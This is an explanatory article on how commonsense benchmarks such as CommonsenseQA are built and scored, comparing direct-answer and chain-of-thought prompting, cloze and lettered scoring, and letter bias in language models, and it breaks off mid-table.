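# Direct-answer and chain-of-thought evaluation on commonsense benchmarks

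## What are commonsense benchmarks, and what are the two ways of asking their questions?

A commonsense benchmark is a fixed set of questions about everyday life, each with an answer key. Researchers use it to test how much a language model knows, or can work out, about things most people take for granted. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Li, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) gives these examples: a car is heavier than an apple, a person feels happy after receiving a gift, and an egg takes less time to cook than a cake takes to bake. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice tests scored by accuracy, the percentage of questions where the model's choice matches the key. A program can compute this without a human judge.

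A researcher can ask a model the same multiple-choice question in two ways. In the direct-answer setting, the model must answer immediately, usually with the letter of one option. In the chain-of-thought (CoT) setting, it writes out some reasoning before answering. The choice of setting can change a model's score, and can even change which of two models scores higher. The main example here is the CommonsenseQA benchmark.

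### Building CommonsenseQA

For *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) wanted questions that people find easy without accompanying text, but that a program could not answer just by noticing which words tend to occur together. They began with ConceptNet, a database of 32 million simple statements, each linking two concepts by a named relation. For example, the relation CapableOf links "gambler" to "lose money". They discarded very general relations and ones that other researchers had already studied heavily, which left 22 relations. After they also removed long, non-English and near-identical concepts, 236,208 statements remained.

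The researchers next grouped the statements in threes, each group with one source concept, one relation and three target concepts. For the source concept "river" and the relation AtLocation, the targets were "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw the four concepts and wrote three questions. Each question had to mention the river and have exactly one of the three targets as its answer. One worker asked where on a river a person could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day (waterfall), and where a person could stand to watch the water fall and stay dry (bridge). Each target is therefore the right answer to one question and a wrong answer to the other two, so a model gains nothing across the set by merely associating rivers with waterfalls. The instructions also told workers to avoid giveaway words, such as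 "open" in a question whose answer is "door".

Workers then added two more wrong options, or distractors, to each question. They took one from ConceptNet, under the same relation, and made up the other. For the cup question, they added "pebble" and "mountain". With five options, random guessing scores 20 percent. To measure how much of the difficulty comes from the distractors, Talmor and colleagues replaced them with random concepts. The accuracy of BERT-large, the strongest model they trained, rose from 55.9 to 92.3 percent.

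Two more workers checked each question, and it stayed in the dataset if at least one of them chose the intended answer. This rule is lenient, so a question with an ambiguous or mistaken answer key could pass. Of the 16,242 questions written, 12,247 passed. Later work usually gives a slightly smaller number. *Beyond Language* (2020), for instance, reports 12,102. The questions average about 13 words or word pieces, and close to half were based on the AtLocation relation, so the benchmark leans heavily towards where things and people are found. In a sample of 100 questions, the researchers counted an average of 1.75 commonsense skills per question, such as knowing what causes what or what a thing is for.

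For a human baseline, the researchers drew 100 questions at random and collected five answers to each from workers who had not helped write the questions. The majority answer was right 88.9 percent of the time. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about six points either way, and a vote among five people removes mistakes that one person would make. A model that scores 87 or 91 percent is near the human baseline, but we can't tell from this evidence whether it does better or worse than people.

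Talmor and colleagues set aside 80 percent of the questions for training, 10 percent for development and 10 percent for testing. They split the questions this way twice, once at random and once so that no source concept appeared in more than one part. The random split was harder for models trained on the data than the split by concept, on which BERT-large scored 63.6 percent. This was probably because a model that had memorised one answer for "river" was then tested on "river" with a different answer. Talmor and colleagues made the random split the primary one, and it has remained the standard. The answers to its test questions are not public, so later papers usually report scores on the development questions, also called the validation set. There are about 1,200 of these, so one percentage point is about 12 questions.

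### Four related benchmarks

Four other benchmarks often appear beside CommonsenseQA, and they differ in subject and in the score that guessing would earn.

- PIQA states a practical goal, such as making Halloween lanterns, and offers two ways of reaching it, only one of which is right (chance 50 percent).
- Social IQa describes a small social scene and asks, with three options, what someone in it feels, wants or will do (chance 33 percent).
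- WinoGrande presents a sentence in which a pronoun or a gap could stand for either of two things, and the model must pick the right one (chance 50 percent).
- StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that depend on steps the question leaves unstated, such as whether a pear would sink in water (chance 50 percent).

Li and colleagues scored their models on the validation sets of the first three, again because the test answers were not public. Many papers on chain of thought treat StrategyQA as a commonsense benchmark, but Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, class it with tests of multi-step reasoning instead.

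### From next-token probabilities to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and the reply grows in this way one token at a time. The probability of a whole reply y, made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, after a prompt x is the product of the steps:

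p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Many experiments on this subject use greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most probable token. In principle, the same prompt then yields the same reply each time.

The two settings use the same model weights, question and options, but the letter's probability depends on different text. Under direct answering, the letter comes first or nearly first, so its probability depends only on the prompt (p(letter | prompt)). With a chain of thought, the model writes some reasoning before the letter, so the letter's probability also depends on that reasoning (p(letter | prompt, reasoning)). An explanation that follows the answer does not count as chain of thought, because the letter is already fixed by then.

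Researchers can prompt a model for a direct answer or a chain of thought, with or without examples. A zero-shot prompt contains only the test question and perhaps some instructions. A few-shot prompt puts a handful of worked questions before the test question, and the model tends to copy their pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) introduced few-shot chain of thought. Its standard prompt showed questions followed only by their answers, and its new prompt added a few sentences of reasoning before each answer. In one of its CommonsenseQA examples, Sammy wants to go where the people are. The reasoning is that the answer must be a crowded place, which rules out the race track, the desert, the apartment and the roadblock. It ends with "So the answer is (b)", where (b) is populated areas.

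Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) then found, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, that examples were not necessary. They started the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", and the model continued with reasoning.

### One question, asked both ways

The river question shows what this looks like in practice. Both prompts can begin with the same text, in what is called the lettered format:

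> Question: On a sunny day, where on a river can you hold a cup upright to catch water?
>
> Answer choices: (A) waterfall (B) bridge (C) valley (D) pebble (E) mountain

The direct-answer prompt might continue, "Give only the letter of the best option, in the form 'Answer: X'." A model that gets the question right replies "Answer: A". The marking program compares the letter after the colon with the key, which is A, and records a 1 if they match and a 0 otherwise. It gives no partial credit, even to a model that favours the waterfall but fails to connect it with the letter A.

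The chain-of-thought prompt might continue instead: "Think step by step, and finish with 'The answer is X'." A successful reply could run: "Catching water in an upright cup requires water that falls from above. The day is sunny, so it cannot be rain. On a river, water falls at a waterfall. The answer is A." This reply is graded against the same answer key as a direct answer and receives the same score. Only the final answer is graded, so a model that reached A through nonsensical reasoning would also score 1.

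Marking the second reply takes more care because the program first has to find the answer in it, a step called answer extraction. A program that took the first capital letter between A and E would pick the C in "Catching", record the answer as the valley, and mark a correct reply wrong. Kojima and colleagues avoided this by prompting twice. After the model finished its reasoning, they appended the words "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is", had the model continue, and looked for the first capital letter only in that short continuation. Few-shot prompts make the second step unnecessary because the worked examples teach the model to end with a set phrase that the program can search for.

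A model may not follow an instruction to answer at once or to reason first. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared the two settings on 14 models and 20 datasets, and checked compliance by measuring how far into each reply the answer began. On CommonsenseQA without examples, each model's average under direct answering was between 7 and 27 characters. For most models it was about 8, the length of "Answer: " including the space. Under chain of thought, the averages ranged from 165 to 1,237 characters. The models evidently followed both instructions, though their reasoning ranged from a couple of sentences to several paragraphs.

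Extraction can also fail badly under direct answering. Kojima and colleagues tested text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, on StrategyQA without reasoning. It scored 12.7 percent with an extraction phrase tailored to the answer format, far below the 50 percent expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions. With the plain phrase "The answer is", it scored 54.3 percent. Such a large change from a few words at the end of the prompt is very unlikely to reflect what the model knew.

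### The CoT gap

The quantity that compares the two settings is the CoT gap, which Sprague and colleagues call the CoT delta. For one model and one set of questions,

CoT gap = accuracy with chain of thought − accuracy with direct answers,

measured in percentage points. A positive gap means that the model scored higher when it reasoned first, and a negative gap that it scored lower.

The gap is a net figure. Some questions flip from wrong to right when the model reasons first, and others flip from right to wrong. If g is the number gained, l the number lost and N the number of questions, then

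CoT gap = 100 × (g − l) / N.

Suppose a model gains 60 correct answers and loses 72 on a set of 1,200 questions. The outcome changes on 132 questions, or 11 percent of the set, but the gap is only −1 point because the gains and losses mostly cancel.

In an early test of text-davinci-002 on CommonsenseQA, with no examples, Kojima and colleagues obtained 64.6 percent with chain of thought and 68.8 percent with direct answers, so the formula gives a gap of −4.2 points. When they repeated both tests with "The answer is" as the extraction phrase, chain of thought scored 64.0 percent and direct answering scored 72.6 percent. The gap roughly doubled to −8.6 points, although the model and the questions were the same.

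## What does a letter-only answer measure?

To answer "A" to the river question, a model has to know something about rivers and falling water, compare the waterfall with four other options before it writes anything, and connect the waterfall with the letter A. Researchers call this last ability symbol binding. A letter-only score combines all three abilities, so a model can score low because it lacks the knowledge or because it has the knowledge but gives the wrong letter.

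Suppose a model would choose the right option on 80 percent of questions, but correctly binds options to letters on only half of them and picks one of the five letters at random on the rest. Its expected score is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50 percent. If a chain-of-thought prompt leads the model to name the option in words and then find its letter, the score could rise by 30 points without any improvement in the model's commonsense knowledge.

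### Scoring the options' text, or a letter

Early tests of large language models usually avoided letters. They used cloze scoring, in which the model never sees the list of options. For the river question it works like this:

1. The program gives the model the question, followed by "Answer:".
2. It adds the text of one option, such as "waterfall", and looks up the probability that the model assigns to each token of that text.
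3. It combines these probabilities into a score, does the same for the other options, and takes the option with the highest score as the model's answer.

Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, compared three ways of combining the probabilities. For an option with tokens x₁ to xₙ and a question q, they are:

- raw probability: P(option | q) = P(x₁ | q) × … × P(xₙ | q, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)
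- length-normalised probability: P(option | q)^(1/n)
- unconditionally normalised probability: P(option | q) / P(option | "Answer: ")

Raw probability favours short options, because each extra token multiplies the score by a number below one. Taking the nth root, where n is the number of tokens in the option, corrects for this. Unconditional normalisation corrects for some phrases being common whatever the question. It divides the option's probability given the question by its probability after the word "Answer:" alone, which measures how much more probable the question makes that option.

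The scoring formula can change which answer is selected. With the invented probabilities below, raw probability selects the bridge, length normalisation selects the valley, and unconditional normalisation selects the waterfall.

| Option | Tokens | Raw | Length-normalised | Probability after "Answer: " alone | Unconditionally normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| waterfall | 2 | 0.0080 | 0.089 | 0.00004 | 200 |
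| bridge | 1 | 0.0300 | 0.030 | 0.00050 | 60 |
| valley | 2 | 0.0147 | 0.121 | 0.00030 | 49 |

In the lettered format, the program can let the model write a reply and look for the letter in it, or it can use first-token scoring, which compares the probabilities of the letters as the next token:

answer = the letter L, from A to E, with the highest P(L | question, list of options)

This takes one run of the model per question. With five options, cloze scoring takes five runs, or ten with unconditional normalisation.

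Cloze scoring needs no symbol binding, and the order of the options cannot affect it. However, the model cannot compare the options, and their wording strongly affects the result, since a correct answer can be improbable text, such as a line from Shakespeare. To measure the effect of wording, Robinson and colleagues randomly changed the case of letters in the options. Cloze accuracy fell by an average of 12.4 points on three benchmarks, while lettered accuracy fell by 1.3. Adding random spaces lowered cloze accuracy by 10.3 points and lettered accuracy by 0.5.

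### Measuring symbol binding

The lettered format only works for models that can match each letter to its answer option, an ability called symbol binding, and in 2022 many could not. Robinson and colleagues asked GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, which of three things grows well in a greenhouse. GPT-3 answered A when pizza was listed first and French beans last, and it answered A again when the order was reversed, so its choice changed from pizza to French beans.

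The proportion of plurality agreement (PPA) measures how consistently a model chooses the same option when the options are reordered. The model answers a question with the options in every possible order, and PPA is the share of orders in which it chooses its most frequent option, identified by text rather than letter. Three options have six possible orders. If a model chooses the waterfall in four of them and the bridge in two, its PPA is 4/6, or 67 percent. A model that always answers A chooses each option twice, because each option comes first in two of the six orders, so its PPA is 33 percent, the minimum for three options. A model that chooses the bridge every time has a PPA of 100 percent even though it is always wrong, because PPA measures consistency and does not measure knowledge.

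On 100 questions from OpenBookQA, a four-option benchmark of elementary science, Codex and the largest version of InstructGPT had a high PPA. OpenAI made both from GPT-3, training Codex further on computer code and InstructGPT to follow instructions. GPT-3 itself had about half their PPA, while a smaller InstructGPT and the older GPT-2 were close to the minimum of 25 percent. All the models became more consistent when the prompt included worked examples.

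Accuracy followed the same pattern. These are the OpenBookQA scores that Robinson and colleagues obtained with five worked examples, in percent:

| Model | Cloze, raw | Cloze, length-normalised | Cloze, unconditionally normalised | Lettered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 35.0 | 46.8 | 57.4 | 41.4 |
| InstructGPT | 41.8 | 49.6 | 58.4 | 77.4 |
| Codex | 43.0 | 51.4 | 65.6 | 83.0 |

Codex leads GPT-3 by 8 points under the best cloze rule and by 42 points when the models answer with letters. Codex is GPT-3 with further training on Python files, and it is unlikely to have learned that much elementary science from them. Most of the 42 points probably come from better symbol binding, the ability to match each answer option to its letter.

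On CommonsenseQA, Robinson and colleagues tested only Codex, and the scores for the two formats were much closer. Without examples, Codex scored 68.5 percent under the best cloze rule and 72.0 percent with letters. With one example the scores were 73.1 and 78.9, and with 79 examples they were 78.6 and 83.2. This comparison favours cloze scoring, because the researchers picked the best of three cloze rules after seeing the results. Without examples, the rules ranged from 57.9 percent (length-normalised) to 68.5 percent (unconditionally normalised), a bigger difference than the one between the best cloze score and the lettered score. Codex also matched letters to answers well on this benchmark. When the researchers moved the right answer to a different letter in every question, its lettered scores dropped by less than one point.

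### Cloze and lettered scores in newer models

In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on 22 openly available models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA without examples in the prompt, the models averaged 69.4 percent with letters and 39.7 percent under cloze scoring.

This 30-point difference is much larger than the one for Codex, and most of it seems to come from the cloze prompt. The prompt was the bare question, without even the word "Answer:", and nothing in it indicated that a short answer should follow. The researchers also used only length normalisation, which had been the weakest rule for Codex in the same situation. Worked examples show the model what kind of text should come next, and the results change when the prompt includes ten of them. The table gives CommonsenseQA accuracy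 in percent for five of the models. "Base" models have only been trained to continue text, while "Instruct" models have had further training to follow instructions.

| Model | Lettered, no examples | Lettered, ten examples | Cloze, no examples | Cloze, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (base) | 51.7 | 28.7 | 39.2 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (base) | 66.5 | 65.9 | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 70.8 | 75.5 | 45.9 | 72.3 |
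| Mistral Nemo 12B (base) | 55.9 | 76.7 | 47.1 | 74.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B (Instruct) | 82.2 | 85.4 | 54.8 | 76.5 |

For the three largest models, the advantage of letters shrinks to between 3 and 9 points, close to the 3 to 6 points for Codex. This is a rough estimate of how much a capable model gains on CommonsenseQA from being given all the options together. Some gain makes sense. For a question about what older people can do, unlike young people, "take trips" is a natural continuation, but a model given the full list also has "grow shorter", which is a better candidate.

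The table also shows that a single letter-only score can be unreliable for a base model. Llama 3.2 3B scores almost 11 points higher than Mistral Nemo without examples, but almost 11 points lower with ten. Llama 3.2 1B scores 23 points lower with examples than without, which puts it not far above the 20 percent expected from guessing, yet its cloze score shows that it can identify the right answer to most of the questions.

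On other benchmarks, cloze scoring gave higher scores. The 22 models averaged 78.0 percent on PIQA with cloze scoring and 60.3 percent with letters. On WinoGrande, they averaged 65.6 percent with cloze scoring and 58.1 percent with letters. The difference was largest on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short text. The models averaged 70.8 percent there with cloze scoring and 34.4 percent with letters, while guessing would score 25 percent. Lee and colleagues attribute the higher cloze scores to the tasks. Models learn by predicting how text continues, so cloze scoring suits a benchmark that involves choosing a continuation.

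The task probably explains only part of cloze scoring's advantage on these benchmarks. Without examples, the base version of Mistral Small scored 25.2 percent on HellaSwag when answering with letters, no better than guessing. The Instruct version scored 86.3 percent with letters, above its cloze score of 80.7 percent, and it also did better with letters on PIQA and WinoGrande. The advantage of cloze scoring therefore seems to depend on weak symbol binding, and it can disappear in a model that has learned to answer lettered questions. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on hand-written rules about which format suits which question, then used it to choose a format for each one. Average accuracy on OpenBookQA was 17 points lower than when they used the better format for every question.

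A second classifier, trained on the models' own results, appeared to work much better. It raised the score of Llama 3.2 1B on PIQA from 76.7 to 88.4 percent, but the gain may come from a leak, because Lee and colleagues list the position of the right answer among the classifier's inputs. With letters, Llama 3.2 1B scored 49 percent on this two-option benchmark, about what a model would score by always giving the same letter. If it did always give the same letter, a classifier given the right answer's position could choose the lettered format when that letter was correct and cloze scoring otherwise. The expected score would be 50 + 0.5 × 76.7, or about 88.3 percent, which is very close to the reported score.

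### From the options to a letter inside the model

A model that writes no reasoning still does a lot of computation before its first output token. For each token in the prompt, it keeps a list of numbers called a hidden state, which every layer of the model updates. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the hidden state at the end of the prompt determines the probabilities of the next token. Information only flows forwards through the text, so the hidden states at option A contain nothing about options B to E. The model can compare all five options only once it has begun to read option E.

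Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, looked for the layers that determine the letter. One of their tests separates binding from knowledge by giving the answer away. The prompt says that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours with letters. Every model in the study could write "yellow" when the prompt had no list, so a wrong letter is a failure to use the format. They then used a method called activation patching:

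1. Run the model on a prompt where yellow is option A, and check that it answers A.
2. Run it on the same question with yellow as option B, check that it answers B, and save the hidden states.
3. Run the first prompt again, but at one layer replace the hidden state at the last token with the saved one from the second prompt.
4. See whether the answer changes from A to B, and repeat for every layer.

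In Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, replacing the hidden state at layer 24 changed the answer from A to B, while replacing it at earlier layers did not. A single attention head caused most of this effect. Later layers, mainly 26 and 29, raised the probability of the chosen letter. Layer 24 had the same role on HellaSwag questions, so the model seems to use one mechanism for easy and hard questions.

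When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's middle layers gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. The model switched to Q, Z, R and X only at layer 29. A small Qwen model did the same at layer 23 of 28. One explanation is that these models first select a position in the list and then look up its symbol.

The colour test also shows that models learn the format separately from the knowledge. The researchers tested copies of the Olmo 7B base model saved at different stages of training. Between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, accuracy on the colour questions rose from near chance to near 100 percent, while some of the same copies still did poorly on harder benchmarks.

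Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found more direct evidence of two stages in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They used school science questions and a version of the colour test, and trained a probe, a simple classifier on the models' hidden states, to identify the winning option. With hidden states from the middle layers, the probe could already do this at the line break after the last option, before the model had read the word "Answer".

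Shuffling the letters while leaving the options' text in place tested whether the probe had picked up the option's position or its letter. At the line break, the same probe still predicted the position of the winning text but not its new letter. Just before the answer, it predicted the letter but no longer the position. We would expect this if the models choose an option first and bind it to a letter later.

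The interventions support only part of this account. When Wong and colleagues copied the winner signal from one prompt to another at the line break, the answer barely changed. Copying it at the opening bracket just before the letter had a strong effect. The early signal is present in the hidden states, but the experiment doesn't show that the models use it to choose a letter. They might go back to the individual options later.

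The two stages may also overlap. In another test, the researchers used prompts with swapped letters and edited the signal that marks an individual option as correct, at the line break after that option. The edit restored 87 percent of the original letter's lost score in Llama and 45 percent in Qwen when they matched options by letter, but almost nothing when they matched them by text. This means the signal is already partly tied to the letter while the model is still reading the list. Both models are small, and neither study used CommonsenseQA.

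### Preferences for letters and positions

A model that cannot match letters to answer options still has to produce a letter, and it often chooses one letter or position more than the others. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested eight models with fewer than two billion parameters, partly on HaluEval, a two-option benchmark where the model must tell a correct answer from an invented one. The correct answer always comes first in the published order. SmolLM2-135M, the smallest model, scored 97.5 percent in this order and 0.5 percent in the reverse order. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, usually chose the second option, scoring 18.8 percent in the published order and 80.2 percent in the reverse order.

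Averaging over both orders gives 49.0 percent for SmolLM2-135M and 49.5 percent for TinyLlama, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Averaging removes the advantage a model gets when the correct answer is in the position it selects more often. However, a score near chance could still mean either that the model doesn't know the answers or that it fails to express them. On HaluEval, cloze scoring gave similar results (47.6 and 54.5 percent), which suggests that neither model knew many of the answers.

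Size alone does not predict which models can answer with letters. On a set of easy science questions, Abbas and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 0.5B scored higher with letters than under cloze scoring, while TinyLlama, with twice as many parameters, dropped to chance with letters. The smallest models Wei and colleagues tested also scored near chance on lettered questions, so their low direct-answer scores are weak evidence about what those models knew.

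### When the first token is not the answer

First-token scoring compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the first position of the reply, but a model may not begin with the letter. It may start with "Sure", repeat the word "Answer", or refuse. The most probable letter at that position may then differ from the one the model would go on to write.

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens in six models on MMLU, a four-option benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. The prompt told the models to give only a single letter. A separate classifier identified the option chosen in each written reply. The mismatch rate is the percentage of questions where the two methods gave different answers. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) added Google's Gemma 7B.

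| Model | Mismatch rate (%) | Accuracy, first token (%) | Accuracy, written reply (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8 | 30.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

First-token scoring underestimated every model's accuracy, and Gemma's by 20 points. Gemma usually began with "Answer:", so its letter was the third token, and the Llama 2 models began with a space. Reading the probabilities at the position where the letter appeared made the answers slightly more consistent, but still less consistent than the written replies. Mixtral had the smallest gap between its two scores, at 0.4 points, even though the two methods disagreed on 9 percent of questions. Most of those disagreements cancelled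 out, which can also happen when comparing direct answers with chain of thought.

First-token answers are also more easily changed by the prompt than written ones. In a test on opinion questions, the prompt for Llama 2 70B contained a dummy example ending in "Answer: C". First-token scoring then recorded C about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when the prompt only asked for a reply starting with a letter. The written replies were spread more evenly. Reordering the options on MMLU also changed the first-token answers of Gemma and the two smaller Llama 2 models more than their written ones, but Mistral 7B v0.2 showed no difference between the two.

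This makes the written reply the better measure of what a user would see, but it may not be a pure direct answer. One reply that the researchers used to train their classifier works out a least common multiple, incorrectly, before it gives a letter, which is a short chain of thought. If such replies are common, part of the difference between the two accuracy columns could come from reasoning. Sprague and colleagues' check on where the answer begins helps here because their direct-answer replies usually had room only for "Answer: " before the letter, and not for reasoning. First-token scoring would have looked for the letter too early in those replies, but a program that reads the text finds it.

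### How much of this remains in stronger models?

Symbol binding fails less often as models get larger and better at following instructions. Mistral Small 24B Instruct did better with letters than under cloze scoring on all eight benchmarks in Lee and colleagues' main comparison. In the Llama 2 family, the mismatch rate fell from 51 percent for the smallest model to 13 percent for the largest. These rates are for models from 2023 and early 2024 and are not a reliable guide to current ones. The mismatch does not arise for any model when the program marks the written reply.

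Models still show some bias towards particular letters. *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on ten-option questions about data from fitness trackers. The right answers were spread evenly over the letters, so an unbiased model would choose each letter about 10 percent of the time. Under direct answering, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose its most common letter 14.5 percent of the time, and Llama 3.2 3B chose its most common letter 51.5 percent of the time. With chain of thought, these figures fell to 10.6 and 13.5 percent. Although the Llama model's choices were then spread more evenly, it answered only 19.6 percent of the questions correctly.

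These questions are much harder than CommonsenseQA, and a preference for a letter has the most influence when a model is unsure. Claude Opus 4.6 got about 40 percent of them wrong even with chain of thought. On everyday questions that a strong model mostly answers correctly, letter preference probably has a smaller effect, and a direct-answer score should mainly reflect knowledge and the comparison of options. This is an inference from a different kind of test. The colour questions are an easy way to check a particular model. The prompt contains the answer, so if the model can repeat the colour but gives the wrong letter, the format caused the error.

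## What changes when the model reasons before it answers?

The reasoning a model writes before its answer may contain a useful fact, a comparison of two options or a mistake, and any of these can change the answer.

### What written reasoning can add

Reasoning first allows a longer calculation. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can only build on the ones below it, so a direct answer rests on at most that many steps in a row. When the model writes a token, that token goes back in at the bottom layer and the calculation can continue from there. For a model with L layers that writes T tokens of reasoning, the longest possible sequence of steps is:

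- with a direct answer: L
- with chain of thought: L × (T + 1)

A model with 32 layers can run at most 32 steps in sequence when it answers directly. If it first writes 100 tokens of reasoning, the limit rises to 3,232. The extra steps help most with problems such as long arithmetic, where each step needs the result of the one before. Talmor and colleagues counted fewer than two commonsense skills per CommonsenseQA question on average, so the extra steps probably help little there.

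Reasoning can also bring facts into the text. A model may have learned the density of a pear in training and still not use it when it must answer at once whether a pear would sink. If it writes the density down first, it can draw on that fact directly when it answers. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) tested three models on StrategyQA with and without the facts needed for each question in the prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent, which helps to estimate how much such facts improve it.

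| Model | Direct | Chain of thought | Direct, facts supplied | Chain of thought, facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.4 | 62.9 | 73.4 | 80.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2 | 66.8 | 76.0 | 81.7 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 57.2 | 60.7 | 71.2 | 73.8 |

The supplied facts raised direct-answer accuracy by 12 to 14 points, while the models' own reasoning raised it by only about 3. The models evidently often failed to recall the facts they needed, or generated less relevant ones. The comparison slightly favors the supplied facts, because they fit each question exactly and so also hint at how to break it down. Reasoning still added 3 to 7 points when the facts were already in the prompt, and that gain probably comes from combining the facts rather than recalling them.

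On a multiple-choice question, the model can also use its written reasoning to compare the options. Kojima and colleagues reproduce a CommonsenseQA question that asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The options are a child's room, a boy's bedroom, own home, a toy store and a house, and the correct answer is the child's room. A model that answers directly might choose the toy store, because toys and toy stores often appear together in its training text. If it reasons first, it may write that shops sell new cars and this one is well used, rule out the toy store, and choose the child's room. Naming the option in words also makes it easier for the model to match its answer to the correct letter, which is called symbol binding.

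### How reasoning can lose a right answer

The toy car question is also a real example of a loss. Without reasoning, text-davinci-002 correctly chose the child's room. With "Let's think step by step", it wrote that a toy car is likely to be in a child's room, which is likely to be in a house, so the car is likely to be in a house. It answered E, the house. Each step is reasonable, but the keyed answer is the most specific place, and the model moved to a more general one.

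In another of Kojima and colleagues' examples, the question is what would be necessary for getting in shape, and the options are (A) good health, (B) exercise, (C) muscle tone, (D) sweat and (E) feeling better. The model correctly chose exercise when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it recommended exercise, a healthy diet and enough sleep, then answered "B, C, and D". Kojima and colleagues found that the model often named several options when it had trouble choosing one. Their marking program would record only the B and mark this reply correct, but it would mark the same reply wrong if the correct answer were muscle tone.

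Both examples result from CommonsenseQA's scoring, which counts only the best option as right. Reasoning about whether each option could be true may leave several acceptable, while a direct answer is just the most probable option. Kojima and colleagues also noted that the reasoning was often sensible when the final answer was wrong. In some of the losses, therefore, the model chose an acceptable answer that the key doesn't count as the best one.

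Reasoning can also introduce a false fact that the rest of the text then builds on. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) induced this error in a model that had correctly classified a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi as implausible. When they shifted its hidden states towards "yes" as it generated text, the model wrote that Messi was a basketball player and classified the sentence as plausible. This shows that a model can make up a fact to fit an answer, but not how often this happens without interference.

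Whether reasoning changes an answer at all depends on how strongly the model preferred one option to begin with. Wan and colleagues measured this preference with normalised entropy:

H = −(1 / log n) × (p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

Here n is the number of options and pᵢ is the probability the model gives option i without reasoning. H is 0 if one option has all the probability and 1 if the options are equally probable. A model that gives 90 percent to one of five options and 2.5 percent to each of the others has an H of 0.29.

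When Mistral 7B was confident in its first choice on a CommonsenseQA question, it wrote shorter reasoning that argued for one option and said less against the others. The reasoning also tended to support the model's first choice, whether or not that choice was right. Most changes of answer, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, came on questions where the model was less confident at first. Reasoning therefore does little to correct confident mistakes, because the model rarely examines the alternatives in the cases where doing so would help most.

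### Experiments that separate the causes

Wei and colleagues tested two explanations for the gain from chain of thought. They used two large Google models, LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. To check whether writing more tokens is enough to produce the gain, they prompted the models to write a row of dots before the answer, one for each character in the equation that solves the problem. Accuracy was about the same as with direct answers.

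The other experiment placed the reasoning after the answer in the worked examples. The prompt still contained the same explanations, but the models answered before writing any of their own. Accuracy was again about the same as with direct answers, so the worked examples do not help merely by making relevant knowledge easier for a model to retrieve.

Longer sequences of steps could still explain the gain after the dots experiment. A row of dots gives the model more room to compute in parallel, but dots carry no intermediate results, so the model cannot build one written result on another. The other experiment does not rule out that the model benefits from facts it writes about the specific question, which is a likely source of gains on commonsense questions. Both experiments also used maths problems rather than CommonsenseQA, where the causes may contribute in quite different proportions.

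Wan and colleagues scored the text of the CommonsenseQA options instead of their letters, which helps to separate out the effect of symbol binding (matching an option to its letter). Olmo 2 7B still scored 14.3 points higher with reasoning, so easier symbol binding cannot explain its gain. Mistral 7B scored 2.1 points lower. However, cloze scores depend heavily on the prompt, and reasoning that ends by naming an option makes that option's text much more probable. Part of Olmo's gain may come from a clearer indication of what kind of text should follow.

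#### Ruling options out

If comparing options is a major benefit, models should be able to explain why an option is wrong. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2024) tested this in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, using 500 questions from each of CommonsenseQA, Social IQa and two science benchmarks. They kept the right option and one wrong option for each question. The models then either selected the right option or eliminated the wrong one, with and without reasoning. With only two options, both methods should always lead to the same choice.

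Elimination was less accurate than selection for all seven models, which came from the GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Falcon families. The table shows the percentage of commonsense questions on which the two methods agreed for two of the largest models.

| Model | Benchmark | Agreement without reasoning | Agreement with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
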